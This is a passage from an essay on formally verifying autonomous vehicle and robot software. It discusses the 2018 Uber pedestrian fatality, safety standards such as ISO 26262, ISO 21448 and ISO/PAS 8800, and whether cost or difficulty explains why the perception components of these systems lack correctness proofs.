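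Engineers could have proved that this software pulls the car over after a side impact and keeps it stopped after a frontal one, but that proof would not have prevented the harm. A stronger property is that the car does not move after any collision that may involve a person. An engineer could prove that the controller obeys this rule, provided perception reports when a person may be involved. A rule against moving after any collision at all would need even less information from perception, but would leave cars blocking traffic after every bump. Pulling over was supposed to be the safe fallback, but here it did harm because it relied on a wrong estimate.

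In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her previous positions each time the label changed, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road. The designers had also not accounted for pedestrians away from a crossing, and the human operator was not watching the road.

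One useful property here is "changing an object's label never deletes its recorded positions". It refers only to the program's own data, so a tool could prove it without a sensor model, unlike the property needed for Waymo's chains. The hard part was thinking of it before the accident. If it had held, the car would probably have had several seconds to recognise her movement, although its predictions also depended on the label.

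A proof of memory safety would not have prevented any of the three accidents. Only preventing the Waymo collisions would have required the full perception specification. Better rules for using uncertain estimates could have prevented the other two accidents, at least in part.

### How safety standards divide the problem

Vehicle safety standards distinguish a system that malfunctions from one that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. A laser-based emergency brake would fall under two of these standards, for different reasons.

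| Standard | Hazards covered | Example | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, including software faults | The code reads past the end of the scan | Hazard analysis, tests against requirements, code analysis, hardware failure rates |
| ISO 21448 | Shortcomings of a system that works as designed, and foreseeable misuse | A shelf above the scanning plane | Analysis of what could trigger a failure, scenario tests, results from simulation and road driving |
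| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors of AI components in vehicles | A detector that misses people with umbrellas | Requirements for training and test data, tests of the trained model, monitoring in use, a reasoned safety argument |

A proof that code has no run-time errors is directly useful as evidence under ISO 26262. The standard recommends formal verification for its higher safety levels, but manufacturers can comply by other means.

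ISO 21448 assumes that nobody can list every dangerous situation in advance. It sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers try to make the known hazards safe and to find the unknown ones, then must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A proof can help with a hazard once somebody has described it. For the unknown ones, the manufacturer needs experience from testing and driving, and ruling out rare failures this way takes an enormous number of hours.

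ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both approaches to AI. It relies heavily on data, because training examples partly replace a written specification. This is reasonable, but engineers still lack good ways to specify what the data should contain. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) identifies a research gap in tools for specifying data requirements and collecting data that meet them. Requiring data to include "pedestrians in all weather" raises the same problem as mentioning pedestrians in a specification.

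None of the three standards requires a proof of correct perception. Neither does UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, which according to Zizyte and colleagues requires engineers to inject faults during tests and monitor the running system. Manufacturers therefore have little regulatory reason to attempt such a proof. Regulators also have little reason to require one, since nobody can supply it.

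### What researchers expect

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* records the views of about 30 people, most of them academics, who met for a week in June 2024. They treat vision as a priority for verification in the coming years and expect that verifying it will take a mix of formal methods, simulation and testing. They also want new specification languages, because existing ones do not capture what it means for a whole vision pipeline to be correct.

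Two of the report's examples show why this is difficult. In the first, a car that misreads a give-way sign as a stop sign stops unnecessarily, but one that misreads it as a 30 mph limit may drive into crossing traffic. An accuracy score counts the two errors equally. In the second, a car mistakes a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian crossing the road. The specification "detect every person" does not define the correct output here, and "report only real people" requires the detector to identify bus advertisements.

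The report places languages for writing contracts between components 10 to 20 years away, and broad acceptance by regulators more than 20 years away. These estimates reflect the judgement of a small group, and the workshop took place before AI models were writing millions of lines of proofs. Some of the tools could arrive sooner if proofs take less effort to write. That would do less to speed up regulatory acceptance, which participants expected to take a long time even once the techniques exist.

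The workshop report also argues that some problems are already solvable with methods that academics know well but engineers do not regularly use. It raises the question of whether AI components should, for now, stay out of the safety-critical parts of a robot. Keeping them out would work for a warehouse robot with a separate laser and an emergency stop, but not for a car that has to recognise pedestrians by camera.

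### Incentives or difficulty

"Some things are difficult, and some things are merely expensive," Mike Dodds writes at the start of Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025). According to the economic explanation for the gap, proofs of perception are merely expensive, and companies verify memory safety instead because it pays better.

A proof adds more against deliberate attacks than against failures that arise in ordinary use. Anthropic justifies its proofs for 123 libraries by arguing that standard defences no longer suffice now that AI can easily find and exploit bugs, and DARPA funded HACMS to keep attackers out. Failure rates measured in ordinary use are a poor guide to such attacks. They are a better guide to failures caused by fog and overhanging shelves, which nobody chooses in order to defeat a detector.

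Memory-safety proofs are also easier to reuse than perception proofs. A proof about an XML parsing library can benefit every product that contains the same compiled code, while a proof that a network recognises a certain doorway is useful in only one building, and only until someone retrains the network or moves the camera.

Incentives probably explain why so much ordinary robot code has no proofs. Memory safety already had a definition, yet ArduPilot and Autoware are only partially verified. Similarly, the developers of the robot arm that hit itself had a clear description of the fault but did not spend the time to remove it.

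The argument is much weaker as an explanation for why proofs of perception lag. Companies that build driverless cars have spent billions of dollars on detecting obstacles, and Cruise lost its permit to run driverless cars in California after a single accident. A convincing proof that a car detects every pedestrian would be worth a great deal of money to any of these companies, even if it covered only one model of car and had to be repeated each year.

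Public agencies paid for the DAIDALUS and ACAS X proofs because preventing collisions between aircraft was valuable enough to justify the work. The proofs do not stop attackers, and each took years of specialised work on one kind of system. Those projects could specify the task exactly because they could start from aircraft positions given as numbers. Developers of driverless cars have at least as much money, but they start from images. The comparison is rough, since the two industries have different regulators and habits, but it suggests that funding can produce a functional proof only where somebody can write the specification.

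As AI makes proofs cheaper to write, it should eventually be easier to test whether cost is the main obstacle to verifying perception. If it is, AI-written proofs should spread from memory safety to perception. So far they have spread to cryptography, compression and parts of programming languages, where a standard or a reference program already defines correct behavior. However, most of these projects were about security, so the economic explanation could also account for their targets.
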